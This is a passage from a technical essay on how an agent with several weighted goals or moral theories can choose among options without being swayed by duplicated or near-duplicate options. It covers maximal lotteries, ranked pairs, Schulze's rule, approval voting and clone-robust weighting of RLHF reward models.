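In the commuter's case, the essential set contains only the taxi, with or without the tram. Laslier studied a clone condition for the set in 2000, but *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that this condition covers only clones between which every voter is indifferent. The set also meets Tideman's broader criterion, because it satisfies a stronger requirement, composition consistency, according to Brandl and Brandt's *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026).

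Nehring's impossibility result does not apply to it because its index is neither continuous nor spread over every first choice. When goals with 51% of the weight rank the taxi first, the index puts all its weight on the taxi. If 2% of the weight moves from those goals to the ones that rank the bus first, the bus beats both rivals and the index puts all its weight on the bus. Nehring objects that such an index ignores too much information. This is a serious drawback for an agent with only a few goals, since any goal with more than half the weight gets its first choice, whatever the others prefer.

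Another drawback is that a maximal lottery sometimes leaves the choice among several options to chance. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) reports simulations in which a maximal lottery gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average, on menus of up to 30. That average includes the cases with a single winner, which become rarer as menus grow. In one set of simulations with 15 voters, some option beat all the others in 98% of cases with three options, but only 59% with fifty.

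The essential set can include an option even when another does at least as well in every comparison. For example, if A beats C and B ties with both, the set contains A and B. Dutta and Laslier considered removing such options step by step, but found that the resulting rule violates monotonicity.

The essential set leaves some choices open, but it is very stable. Nehring's 2023 lecture shows that, except when ties leave more than one maximal lottery, it is the only ordinally efficient rule whose result stays the same when the agent deletes options the rule did not choose. The manager who would hire C, but would hire B if A dropped out, has a cycle among his three applicants. His essential set contains all three, so removing A deletes an option the rule chose.

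An agent that has to act must still pick one member. If it uses a fixed procedure, Moulin's theorem applies, and on some menus becoming more confident in a theory can lead the agent to an option that the theory ranks lower. The agent could instead draw from the maximal lottery. Nehring's argument for doing so doesn't require choosing an index. A maximal lottery's expected score is at least zero under any index weights, while any single option the traveller picks has a negative score under some weights. For instance, the train scores −10 under an index that puts all its weight on the bus. The guarantee holds only before the draw. Once she has drawn the train, the plane or the bus, one of the other two beats it.

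## The view that similarity should set the weights, and the evidence from reward models

An agent's variants are often near-duplicates that are not clones, like two buses with a train arriving between them. A rule that discounts only clones treats such options as unrelated. Maximal lotteries have a similar weakness. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that these lotteries ignore exact duplicates but can change when a near-duplicate is added, however close it is to the original.

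On the similarity view, the agent compares the options themselves instead of their places in the rankings. It chooses a distance measure between options and gives each option a *similarity weight*, which is smaller the more close neighbours the option has. A group of near-duplicates then counts about as much as one option with no close neighbours. An option's score is still a weighted average of its margins, but it uses similarity weights instead of sizes or index weights.

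Researchers have developed this idea furthest for training language models on human comparisons, where the voters are people and the options are possible responses to a prompt.

### Reward learning as a Borda count

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. They use many such comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which gives every response a numerical reward. They then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards without moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

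The fit usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers y to z depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

A reward difference of 0 gives a chance of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. If some set of rewards matches every comparison exactly, duplicates do no harm, because a copy with the same reward as the original matches its comparisons too. But when annotators disagree, there may be no such set. If most prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a, no three numbers can reproduce all three majorities. The fitted rewards are then a compromise that depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

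Halpern and colleagues describe this compromise in an idealised setting, where the developers know every preference rate and can give each response any reward. Let D(z) be the probability of drawing z as a comparison response. The fitted rewards then rank the responses by

B(y) = Σ_z D(z) × P(y over z),

which is the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a randomly drawn response. The proof is short. The fit minimises

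−Σ_y Σ_z D(y) D(z) P(y over z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The derivative with respect to r(y) is

D(y) Σ_z D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)].

At the minimum this is zero, so for every response that has some chance of being drawn,

B(y) = Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts for y. Once the rewards of the comparison responses are fixed, this win rate is the same increasing function of r(y) for every y, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher B.

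Ernst Zermelo found the last equation in the 1920s while studying tournament results. He assumed that the Bradley–Terry model is true, but the ranking result does not require it.

B is a Borda score with a measure, where D gives the sizes of the options. The margin of y over z is 2P(y over z) − 1, so MacAskill and colleagues would give y a score of 2B(y) − 1, which ranks the responses in the same order as B.

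The rewards need not match how strongly annotators feel, even though they look like distances between options. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, compare two populations. In one, each person prefers b to a two thirds of the time. In the other, half the people prefer b almost always, by an arbitrarily large margin in reward, while the rest prefer it only about a third of the time. Annotators choose b at the same overall rate in both populations, so no algorithm can determine from these comparisons which average reward is right.

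Real reward models also depart from the ideal fit because they score all responses with one function. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that fitting a linear function can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers. Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting, in which case the ideal fit follows Copeland's rule instead of the Borda count.

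### A measure that nobody chose

Developers commonly draw the comparison responses from the language model after its first round of fine-tuning, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. The measure D then reflects what the model tends to write, much as if Sophie weighted her options according to her habits.

With direct sampling, an answer that makes up 60% of the model's output gets 60% of the comparisons, however many ways the model words it. That share is still arbitrary, because it depends on how often the model happens to give the answer, and annotators had no part in setting it.

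The number of wordings matters when developers turn the samples into a list of distinct texts and count each text equally. Suppose they sample 100 replies to a yes-or-no question. Fifty are just the word "No", and fifty explain, each in different words, why the answer is yes. If the developers delete exact repeats, one "No" and 50 explanations remain, so the share of yes answers rises from 50% to 98%.

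Paraphrases therefore split options without anyone intending it. Halpern and colleagues expect them to be common because language models tend to produce a few kinds of answer in many forms, which differ in wording, length or order of explanation. Annotators may slightly prefer some forms to others, but the number of forms depends on sampling and filtering as much as on what people want. Later training can magnify any resulting error in the rewards because it multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

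### Robustness to approximate clones

Procaccia and colleagues represent each response by a point in space, such as the list of numbers that a language model uses to encode a text's meaning. They assume that annotators' rewards change gradually across this space, meaning that for some constant K, every annotator's rewards for two responses differ by at most K times the distance between the responses.

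An algorithm is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one has only two small effects:

- the new response and the one it resembles get rewards within δ of each other;
- no existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

The definition applies only when the data match the annotators' true preference rates, because otherwise the extra comparisons could supply real information. It is stricter than Tideman's criterion in that it protects every reward, not just the winner. But it covers only responses that are close in space, while Tideman's clones can be as different as a bicycle and a kayak.

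Procaccia and colleagues show that standard reward learning fails this test, using an example with three responses, a, b and c, and three groups of annotators. Each group gives its first choice a reward of ln 100, its second ln 10 and its last 0, so its members prefer each response to the one ranked just below it at odds of ten to one. The first group has 40% of the annotators and ranks a above b above c. The second has 30% and ranks c above a above b. The third has 30% and ranks b above c above a.

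a beats b by 28 percentage points, b beats c by 28, and c beats a by 10. If each response counts equally, the Borda scores are 18 for a, 0 for b and −18 for c. Adding an exact copy of c lowers a's score to 8 and raises b's to 28, so b overtakes a. The copy is at distance zero from c, so no ε is small enough to rule out this reversal.

Their remedy is to weight each response by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. In their example, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) get similarity weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response at (0.9, 1), close to the one at (1, 1), changes the weights as follows.

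| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The two neighbours together have 0.42, only a little more than the original had alone. The *weighted estimator* counts each comparison between x and y in proportion to w(x) × w(y), where w is the similarity weight. Like the paper's version of the standard estimator, it also includes a small penalty on large rewards so that the fit always has a solution.

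Procaccia and colleagues prove that this estimator is robust to approximate clones. The new response's region comes almost entirely from that of the response it resembles, so the combined weight of the two differs from the original's by order ε. Dividing the weight between them would leave every reward unchanged if annotators treated the two identically, but annotators treat them only almost identically, which adds another difference of order ε. With the penalty term, differences of this size change the rewards by at most order √ε.

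They also show that the estimator ranks responses by their weighted win rate, Σ_y w(y) × P(x over y). This is again a Borda count with a measure, but each response's weight is now its share of the space instead of its frequency in the sample. The method treats every point in the space as a possible response and substitutes the nearest response in the data, much as a Broad count would use all conceivable options.

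### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested the two estimators on descriptions of Paris. They had the language model GPT-4o-mini write descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and then act as annotators with different interests. Forty percent of the annotators ranked romance first, then art, then food. Thirty percent ranked food first, then romance, then art, and thirty percent ranked art first, then food, then romance.

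The researchers made two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. They drew the topics at random from food, art and romance for the first, and added "restaurants", a near-duplicate of food, as a fourth topic for the second. They then trained small neural networks on numerical encodings of the texts and averaged the results over 20 runs.

The standard estimator gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. A Borda count predicts this switch. If every annotator always followed its stated interests, romance would beat art by 40, art would beat food by 40, and food would beat romance by 20. Romance would then win with a score of 20, against 0 for art. Adding restaurants as an exact copy of food would lower romance to 0 and raise art to 40.

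With the weighted estimator, the average reward of each topic stayed roughly the same across the two datasets. The researchers modelled the space of possible responses as a cube with sides of length 1. Much of that cube may correspond to no sensible answer, so they also tried a space closer to the observed responses. Romance came first on both datasets with either space.

The experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in a trained network, but not how often it causes problems. The researchers gave the simulated annotators cyclic preferences and chose topics that divide the responses neatly. They acknowledge that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might be more balanced, and that the results do not show how common clones are in practice.

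The experiment also departs from the theorem, which assumes many comparisons of every pair, because each generated text appeared in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar texts and treating each group as a single option. But somebody must then decide which texts belong together, which again raises the problem of which options to merge.

### Sharing weight where options overlap

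Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, treat the general problem of weighting points that may crowd together. Their main application is to benchmarks, collections of tasks used to compare AI systems. The tasks act as voters there, and several similar tasks would give one ability too much influence. The same mathematics applies to options on a menu. They want a method of weighting to meet five conditions:

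- Every option has some weight.
- Options in symmetrical positions have equal weight.
- Options that are close enough have nearly equal weight.
- Moving the options slightly changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy of an option changes weights only in its neighbourhood.

The weights of Procaccia and colleagues violate the third condition. In the square, the two neighbouring responses had weights of 0.025 and 0.395, and moving the responses closer together would not even out the weights. This inequality is harmless if preferences change gradually, because comparing an option with either neighbour then gives almost the same margin.

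It does matter for goals that only rank options, because an inferior variant loses to the original by 100 points however close the two are. Suppose goals with 30% of the weight prefer project a to project b, and goals with the other 70% prefer b. The projects are at 0 and 1 on a line of length 1, so each has a similarity weight of 0.5. Project b wins by 20 to −20.

Now the agent adds a wasteful version of a at 0.02. The original keeps only the space up to 0.01, the wasteful version takes 0.50, and b gets the remaining 0.49. The original scores 0.49 × −40 + 0.50 × 100, or about 30, and b scores about 20, so adding a single near-duplicate has made the original win. The robustness theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that annotators are close to indifferent between responses that are close together.

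Berriaud and Wattenhofer's method avoids such lopsided weights. It draws a ball of the same radius around each option and treats every point inside a ball as a voter whose single vote is split equally among the options whose balls contain that point. An option's similarity weight is its share of the total vote. With a radius of 0.2, the balls around project a and its wasteful version overlap almost completely, so each has a weight of about 0.26, and b has 0.49. Project a then scores about 6 and b about 20, so b still wins. But six versions of project a in the same place would be enough for a to win, as with equal sizes.

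Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that two of the five conditions conflict with a natural sixth, that a group of near-copies should keep the weight of the single option it replaces. Suppose there is one option on its own and a group of three that are very close together. By symmetry and the new condition, the lone option and the group each get about half the weight. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, the same reasoning within the group gives the third about a quarter and the other two about an eighth each. But all three are near-copies of one another, and near-copies should have nearly equal weight.

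They therefore require only that the weights of distant options stay fixed. Under their method, "distant" means at least twice the radius away. An option at a moderate distance can gain or lose weight when its neighbours multiply, so the radius determines which options share a vote. Averaging the results over several radii still requires choosing how much each radius counts.

The proof that the method meets all five conditions also depends on using straight-line distance. If distance is measured along a street grid, two options equally far from a third can get different weights, because their balls overlap its ball by different amounts. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave other ways of measuring distance as an open problem.

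### What counts as close

All these methods require someone to choose a distance first. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave that choice to the user. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the guarantee of Procaccia and colleagues holds only relative to a chosen encoding, distance and space of possible responses. In their view, developers no longer have to find the duplicates, but they do have to specify when two responses count as close.

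Sophie's case shows how much can depend on the choice of distance. If the distance reflects whether she intervenes, flicking the switch and pushing the man are close. Each might then get a quarter of the weight, and doing nothing wins by 10 to 7.5. If the distance instead reflects whether she touches anyone, doing nothing and flicking the switch are close, and pushing the man gets half the weight. Flicking the switch then wins by 30 to 15. Both distances reflect real differences between her options, and her moral theories would differ on which of the two matters.

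Replies with similar wording can also differ greatly. "Take one tablet a day" and "take ten tablets a day" have almost the same wording, and a goal of sounding friendly would rank them side by side, but a goal of keeping the patient safe might rank dozens of other replies between them. A distance based on wording would still make the two share a vote. The assumption of gradual change can still hold, but only with a very large K, and the theorem may then protect only against differences much smaller than one word.

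The reverse mistake gives an agent more room to influence the result. Two versions of a plan can be far apart in ways that make no difference to any of the agent's goals, as when one reply is in English and another in French. For example, the responses a, b and c from the proof could be at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of the square. With the weights of Procaccia and colleagues, a wins by about 3 to 0. If the agent adds a version of c at (0.8, 1), and every annotator gives it the same reward as c, the two versions together have 0.456 of the weight, compared with 0.375 for c alone, and b wins by about 4 to 2. The version at (0.9, 1) was too close to c to have this effect. To increase a plan's influence as a comparison, an agent should therefore vary it as widely as possible in features that make no difference to its goals.

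This weakness matters less for reward models than for an agent that writes its own list of options, because developers can settle on an encoding before they collect any responses. The encoding only has to place most paraphrases closer to one another than to different answers. Even a rough measure of distance may work better than counting every text equally.

An agent that wants to avoid an outside distance can't read one directly from its goals, because ordinal goals contain no distances. Counting the options ranked between two others would make closeness depend on the menu again. The agent could instead call two options close if they have nearly the same margin against every other option. The commuter's two buses would then be close if the goal of arriving early, which ranks the train between them, had little weight. If there were no train, they would be at distance zero. The bicycle and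 the kayak would also be at distance zero, because clones have identical margins against every other option. This distance doesn't measure how similar the options are in themselves, and using it would discount clones whether or not they resemble each other.

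## The view that the voting rule should ignore clones

An agent that is willing to treat all clones alike can give up positional rules and use a voting rule whose result clones cannot change. It then needs no distance or other set of weights. The argument for this is that sizes, index weights and similarity weights all repair a problem that the Borda count creates by adding up margins over the whole menu. The result of a rule that uses margins without adding them up need not depend on how often the menu lists the same option.

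### Tideman's criterion

Tideman's criterion has two parts, which apply whenever the menu contains a clone set:

- A member of the clone set wins if and only if some member still wins after one of them leaves the menu.
- An option outside the clone set wins if and only if it still wins after any clone leaves the menu.

His school election violates both. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and her friend Charlotte's 11. If each girl's supporters ranked the other second, the two girls form a clone set, and Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 if Charlotte had not run.

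The *single transferable vote* meets the criterion. Its single-winner form, also called instant-runoff voting, eliminates the option with the fewest first places, passes its votes to the next remaining option on each ballot, and repeats this until one option has more than half the votes. In the school election it eliminates Charlotte, and Michelle wins by 23 to 13, just as she would have if Charlotte had not run. The same holds for any clone set, because an eliminated clone's votes go to other clones as long as any remain, so the last clone has exactly the votes it would have had as the only one.

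However, this rule has serious faults as a way to combine goals. If four goals have different first choices but share a second choice, the rule eliminates that second choice immediately. An option can also lose because it gained support. Suppose components with 39% of the weight rank a above b above c, 35% rank b above c above a, and 26% rank c above a above b. The rule eliminates c, and a wins by 65 to 35. Now suppose the agent becomes more confident in the first ranking, which puts a at the top and c at the bottom, and moves 10 percentage points of weight to it from the second. Then b has the fewest first places and is eliminated, its weight passes to c, and c beats a by 51 to 49.

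### Ranked pairs

Tideman designed the *ranked pairs* rule to meet his criterion and also to elect any option that beats every other. It works as follows:

1. List the head-to-head results in order of margin, largest first.
2. Go down the list and lock in each result, unless it would complete a cycle with results already locked in.
3. Choose the option at the top of the resulting ranking.

For the traveller, the plane beats the bus by 40, the train beats the plane by 20, and the bus beats the train by 10. Ranked pairs locks in the first two results, which place the train above the plane and the plane above the bus. It skips the third because it contradicts that order, so the train wins.

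Under the Borda count, she could make the bus win by listing six train carriages separately. Ranked pairs still begins by locking in the plane over the bus. It then locks in each of the six carriages over the plane and skips all six results that put the bus over a carriage, so one of the carriages wins. If all her goals ranked the quiet carriage above the other five, ranked pairs would lock in those results first, with a margin of 100, but they would determine only which carriage she takes.

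The general reason is that clones have identical margins against any outside option. Unless other results have exactly the same margin, the rule locks in or skips all the clones' results against that option together. The order within the clone set cannot interfere either. If a chain of locked results led from one clone through an outside option to a second clone, the last result in the chain would also hold against the first clone. That would complete a cycle, which the rule never allows.

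This argument requires only that the two directions in which Sophie could flick the switch have the same margins against every other option. They do, so the argument applies even though the directions are not strictly clones in Tideman's sense. His definition excludes a set if some voter ranks an outside option level with one of its members, and the simple Kantian theory ranks pushing the man level with flicking the switch in either direction. Under ranked pairs, Sophie should do nothing whether she lists flicking the switch as one option or two, because doing nothing beats both flicking the switch and pushing the man by 20.

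Equal margins elsewhere on the menu can make the original rule sensitive to clones. The rule considers every way of breaking ties in the list and accepts any resulting winner. In *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, Zavist and Tideman (1989) found a case with nine voters and seven candidates in which one candidate can win only if a clone of another is present. They fix this by breaking all ties according to a single voter's ranking. An agent with only a few components will often need this fix, because few different margins are possible. In the judge's case, for example, conviction loses to both alternatives by exactly 30. She would have to choose one theory to break ties, which would give that theory slightly more influence than its weight.

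*Schulze's rule* also meets the criterion. It compares two options by the chains of victories between them, and the strength of a chain is its smallest margin. The train beats the plane by 20 and the plane beats the bus by 40, so the chain from train to bus has a strength of 20. The bus beats the train directly, but only by 10, so Schulze's rule ranks the train above the bus. Extra carriages would create more chains, but none stronger than those already there.

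### Choosing the right clone

*Composition consistency* addresses which member of a clone set should win, a question that independence of clones leaves open. It requires the rule to give the same result as a two-stage procedure that first treats each clone set as a single option and then applies the rule again within the winning set.

*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* uses a twelve-voter example to show that the single transferable vote fails this test. Two versions of one option, a₁ and a₂, compete with b and c:

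- three voters rank a₁ above a₂ above b above c;
- two rank a₂ above a₁ above b above c;
- four rank b above c above a₂ above a₁;
- three rank c above a₂ above a₁ above b.

The rule eliminates a₂ and then c, and a₁ beats b by 8 to 4. The right plan has won, but in a version that nine of the twelve voters rank below a₂. For an agent, this could mean taking the bus by a route that goals with 75% of the weight rank below another bus route.

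Schulze's rule also fails composition consistency, because chains of pairwise comparisons that leave the clone set and return to it can outweigh a direct comparison between two clones. Ranked pairs satisfies it if one fixed voter breaks the ties, but then the rule doesn't treat voters equally. If each voter takes a turn as tie-breaker and all the resulting winners are counted as winners, the rule treats voters equally and remains independent of clones, but it is no longer composition consistent.

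The same paper gives a method for making almost any rule composition-consistent, including positional ones. It finds all the clone sets, applies the rule to the sets as if each were a single option, and then applies the rule again inside the winning set. An agent could therefore keep the Borda count, modified in this way. When the commuter adds nine stops to walk back to, the modified count merges all ten ways of taking the bus into one option, and the taxi wins by 90 to 10.

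But the method does nothing when there are no exact clone sets, and a goal with very little weight can eliminate them. Suppose the commuter gives 89% of the weight to arriving early, 10% to spending little and 1% to waiting under a shelter. Her own stop and every second stop behind it have shelters, so the new goal ranks the buses from those stops above the taxi and the other buses below it. There are now no clone sets, so the method falls back on the plain Borda count, and the bus from her own stop beats the taxi by 822 to 790. Ranked pairs still chooses the taxi, which beats every bus by at least 78 percentage points.

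A rule may ignore clones without people being able to see that it does. Berker and colleagues call a rule *obviously independent of clones* if an onlooker who has a full record of the count, but can do only a small, fixed amount of calculation, can follow why clones have no effect. They prove that the single transferable vote and ranked pairs have this property and that Schulze's rule lacks it. In elections, the property can affect who stands, since a candidate who doubts the rule may withdraw to avoid splitting the vote. An agent's options cannot withdraw, so the property matters mainly to somebody who wants to check the agent's choice.

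### Combining groups of goals

Maximal lotteries, used earlier to define the essential set, are also composition-consistent. The traveller's lottery gives the train a probability of 4/7, and if she lists the carriages separately, their probabilities add up to 4/7.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved that, under some mild conditions, the rule that selects these lotteries is the only one that satisfies both composition consistency and *population consistency*. Population consistency means that if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery (or the same certain choice, which counts as a lottery), the two groups together should choose it as well. Their theorem concerned shares of voters, which suits an agent whose components have weights. Brandl and Brandt extended it to elections with a finite number of voters. The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of possible options, which is reasonable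 for an agent that can always split an option further.

Positional rules are population-consistent because they add up points, and an option with the most points in both groups has the most overall. Ranked pairs is not. Suppose that the traveller's existing goals now have half the weight and a second group of goals has the other half. In the second group, the train beats the plane by 2 and the bus by 2, while the bus beats the plane by 36. Each group on its own chooses the train. When she combines them, the margins are the averages of those in the two groups:

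| Contest | First group | Second group | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train over plane | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| Bus over train | 10 | −2 | 4 |
| Plane over bus | 40 | −36 | 2 |

Ranked pairs locks in the train's win over the plane and the bus's win over the train, then skips the plane's win over the bus because it would create a cycle. The bus wins, though neither group would have chosen it.

Brandl and Brandt show that if a voting rule satisfies independence of clones and doesn't use chance, two groups can choose the same option separately and have it rejected when their votes are combined. An agent that wants clones to have no effect must therefore either draw lots or accept that two groups of its goals can be overruled in this way.

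Instead of using maximal lotteries, the agent could pick one component at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follow its first choice. This rule is population-consistent, and cloning an option leaves every other option's chances unchanged. But it isn't composition-consistent. Only the components that rank a clone set first influence which of its members the agent picks, while the two-stage procedure would draw again from all the components. The rule also gives up compromise, so the judge would have a 35% chance of convicting an innocent man.

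### When more confidence leads to a worse option

MacAskill and colleagues rejected rules that always elect an option that beats all others because of Moulin's theorem, which also applies to ranked pairs. In a case with four options, greater confidence in a theory can lead the rule to choose an option that the theory ranks lower. The agent at first gives no credence to a theory that ranks a above d above c above b, then gives it 10% and reduces the weights of all the others by a tenth.

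| Contest | Margin before | Ranked pairs | Margin after | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 50 | lock in | 55 | lock in |
| c over b | 40 | lock in | 46 | lock in |
| b over d | 30 | lock in | 17 | skip |
| d over c | 20 | skip | 28 | lock in |
| d over a | 20 | skip | 8 | lock in |
| a over c | 10 | lock in | 19 | lock in |

At first a wins. It loses to d head to head, but the rule skips that result because it has already ranked a above b and b above d. The new theory ranks a first, but it also weakens b's victory over d and strengthens d's victory over c, so the rule now skips b's victory over d. The rule then accepts d's victory over a, and d wins.

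Tarsney proposes a different pairwise rule for ordinal theories, Richard McKelvey's version of the *uncovered set*. Option A covers option B if A beats B and does at least as well as B against every other option, counting only wins, ties and losses. The agent may choose any option that no other option covers. Tarsney argues that this rule mostly avoids MacAskill's objection.

The four-option case supports him. Option a covers c because a beats c, and both beat b and lose to d. Nothing covers a, b or d, so the agent may choose any of the three. The new theory changes the size of every margin but reverses none of the pairwise results, so the uncovered set stays the same. If the set has only one member, that option beats all the others, and more confidence in a theory that ranks it first can only increase its margins.

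The objection still has some force when there is a cycle. Suppose x beats z by 20, y beats x by 20, and z beats y by only 4, so all three are uncovered. If the agent gives 10% to a new theory that ranks x above y above z, y still beats x by 8 and now beats z too. Only y is then uncovered, even though the new theory ranks x first. However, the rule had not singled out x before the change, so the agent has not abandoned a clear winner.

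McKelvey's version is also composition-consistent. Clones have the same results against every outside option, so an outside option covers all of them or none, and they all cover the same outside options. But the 2025 paper on composition consistency finds that another version, which doesn't require an option to beat what it covers, fails even Tideman's criterion.

The main drawback of the uncovered set is that it often contains more than one option. In the table, three of the four options remain, so the agent needs another method to pick one. If it uses a fixed method, Moulin's theorem applies again.

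### Approval as an absolute judgement

Under *approval voting*, each component approves any number of options instead of ranking them, and the option whose approvers have the most total weight wins. Tideman points out that a voter who sees no difference between two candidates can be expected to approve of both or neither, so exact duplicates have no effect. Approval voting also suits theories that leave some options incomparable, since a theory can approve of two options without ranking one against the other.

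Approval voting's protection against clones depends on how voters decide what to approve. If every pupil in Tideman's school election had approved only of a first choice, Tideman would still have won by 13 to 12 and 11. Similarly, if a component approves of the better half of the menu, adding bad options moves others into that half. But if a component judges each option independently of the others, changing the menu cannot affect an existing option's score.

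An absolute judgement requires knowing which options are acceptable, and a ranking doesn't show this. Kant's ethics may provide this information, because it forbids some acts and permits others. A goal of arriving early provides it only if some arrival time counts as early enough. The result can depend on where the line between acceptable and unacceptable options falls. If each of the judge's three theories approves only of its top-ranked verdict, conviction wins with 35%, but if each approves of its top two, the retrial wins with 100%.

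Approval voting also discards most of each component's ranking. If every component approves of boarding the bus at the commuter's own stop and of boarding the same bus one stop earlier, the two options tie, even though every component prefers the first. The agent can break such a tie with the rankings, as long as the ranking rule it uses does not bring back the original problem.

### An option that is nobody's clone

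Rules that ignore clones can still respond to other additions. Suppose components with 60% of the weight prefer b to a, so b wins when these are the only options. The agent then adds c, and the full rankings are as follows:

- 40% rank a above c above b;
- 30% rank c above b above a;
- 30% rank b above a above c.

Every component still ranks a and b as it did before. But a beats c by 40 and c beats b by 40, while b beats a by only 20. Ranked pairs locks in the first two results and skips the third, so a wins. Schulze's rule also chooses a, because the chain from a through c to b has a strength of 40. The Borda count and the pluri-Borda rule, which weights each comparison by first choices, choose a too.

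Tideman's criterion does not forbid this, because the menu contains no clone set. The second ranking separates a from c, the third separates b from c, and the first separates a from b. The change is also not clearly a mistake, since c could be a genuine alternative and a does much better against it than b does. But the rule would give the same result if the agent had added c only to make a win.

For such an addition to change the winner from b to a, the new option must beat b head to head, because these rules choose b if b beats everything. The addition also cannot make an option with very little support win. No ranking can agree with all three steps of the cycle, so each component opposes at least one step, and the three margins sum to at most 100. The margin of b over a must be the smallest of the three, and so less than 33⅓. Components with more than a third of the weight must therefore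 rank a above b.

With a longer cycle of n options, a share of just over 1/n can be enough. The threshold is the same as for inferior variants under the Borda count, but the additions are much harder to find than wasteful versions of a. To change the outcome under ranked pairs, the components must disagree about a series of options in a particular circular pattern, and no component may have more than half the weight. The commuter who gives 90% of the weight to arriving early will take the taxi under ranked pairs whatever else she lists.

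No voting rule can remove the problem entirely. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning every possible set of rankings into one overall ranking can meet three conditions:

- If every component prefers x to y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of x and y depends only on how the components rank those two.
- No single component always determines the overall ranking.

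The a–b–c case shows the conflict. Suppose a rule follows the majority whenever there are only two options. If it chooses a from all three, removing c makes b win. If it chooses b, removing a makes c win, and if it chooses c, removing b makes a win. Whichever option the rule chooses, removing one of the losing options changes the result.

Zavist and Tideman therefore present independence of clones as a weaker substitute for consistency across all menus, which cycles make impossible. An agent can also escape Arrow's theorem by giving up something else. If it always follows its weightiest component, as Gracely recommended for moral theories, it violates only the third condition. If it uses absolute approval, it no longer relies on rankings alone.

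The weaker substitute covers only exact clones. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how close two options are to being clones by the share of voters who rank something between them. With four or more options, the single transferable vote, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule can fail to ignore near-clones, however small this share is. In one of his examples, a wins under ranked pairs when its near-clone b is also an option. If b is removed, c wins, and if a is removed, d wins, so neither a nor b wins without the other present.

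Such failures require very close contests. If components with 1% of the weight rank other options between two near-clones, the near-clones' margins against any outside option differ by at most 2 percentage points. Removing one near-clone can then change a ranked pairs result only if some margins are within about 2 points of each other or of zero. Delemazure's example uses margins that shrink towards zero as the two options come closer to being clones. No one yet knows whether any sensible rule avoids these failures completely.

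### What happens on real ballots

Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, added clones to the ballots of 999 multi-seat Scottish local elections. They placed each clone directly below the original candidate on every ballot that listed that candidate, then checked whether any losing candidate would have gained a seat.

Under the Borda count, the results depended on how the researchers scored candidates whom a voter had left off the ballot. At least one loser could gain a seat through cloning in 770 elections if these candidates all received the points for the next free place, and in 223 if they received nothing. There were no such elections under the single transferable vote. When the researchers placed the clone above the original on about half the ballots, the two Borda figures fell to 479 and 4, which fits the finding that clones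 are most powerful when every voter ranks them below the original.

The rules differed less when the test used only the candidates who had stood. Removing a losing candidate changed the set of winners in 49 elections under the Scottish form of the single transferable vote, and in 165 and 44 elections under the two versions of Borda. Clones also affected results under the single transferable vote. In 191 elections, a clone placed below a winner took a second seat, which is possible only when there are several seats to fill. The voters had cast their ballots for a single transferable vote election, and might have voted differently under another rule.

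Delemazure tested single-winner rules on Scottish ballots and on rankings by small discussion groups. In the second dataset, each group of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise the group's opinions. More than a third of these groups had at least one pair of exact clones, but no Scottish election did. The table gives the percentage of cases in which removing one clone from a pair left the result unchanged, counting a win for the remaining clone as no change. Near-clones are pairs that at least 80% of voters, but not all, ranked next to each other.

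| Ballots and removal | Instant runoff | Ranked pairs | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, one of two near-clones | 94 | 94 | 84 | 84 |
| Scotland, any loser | 93 | 98 | 84 | 68 |
| Groups, one of two exact clones | 100 | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| Groups, one of two near-clones | 85 | 83 | 71 | 73 |
| Groups, any loser | 90 | 95 | 78 | 74 |

The two rules that ignore exact clones were also more stable with near-clones, although theory does not guarantee this. Under ranked pairs, cases like a, b and c were rare. In 98% of the Scottish elections, removing any one loser left the winner unchanged. The figure was 95% for the discussion groups, which are more like an agent with a handful of goals. But nobody had added a candidate or statement to create a cycle, so these percentages do not measure how often an agent could find an option like c if it searched for one.

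## Whether there is one correct way to count options

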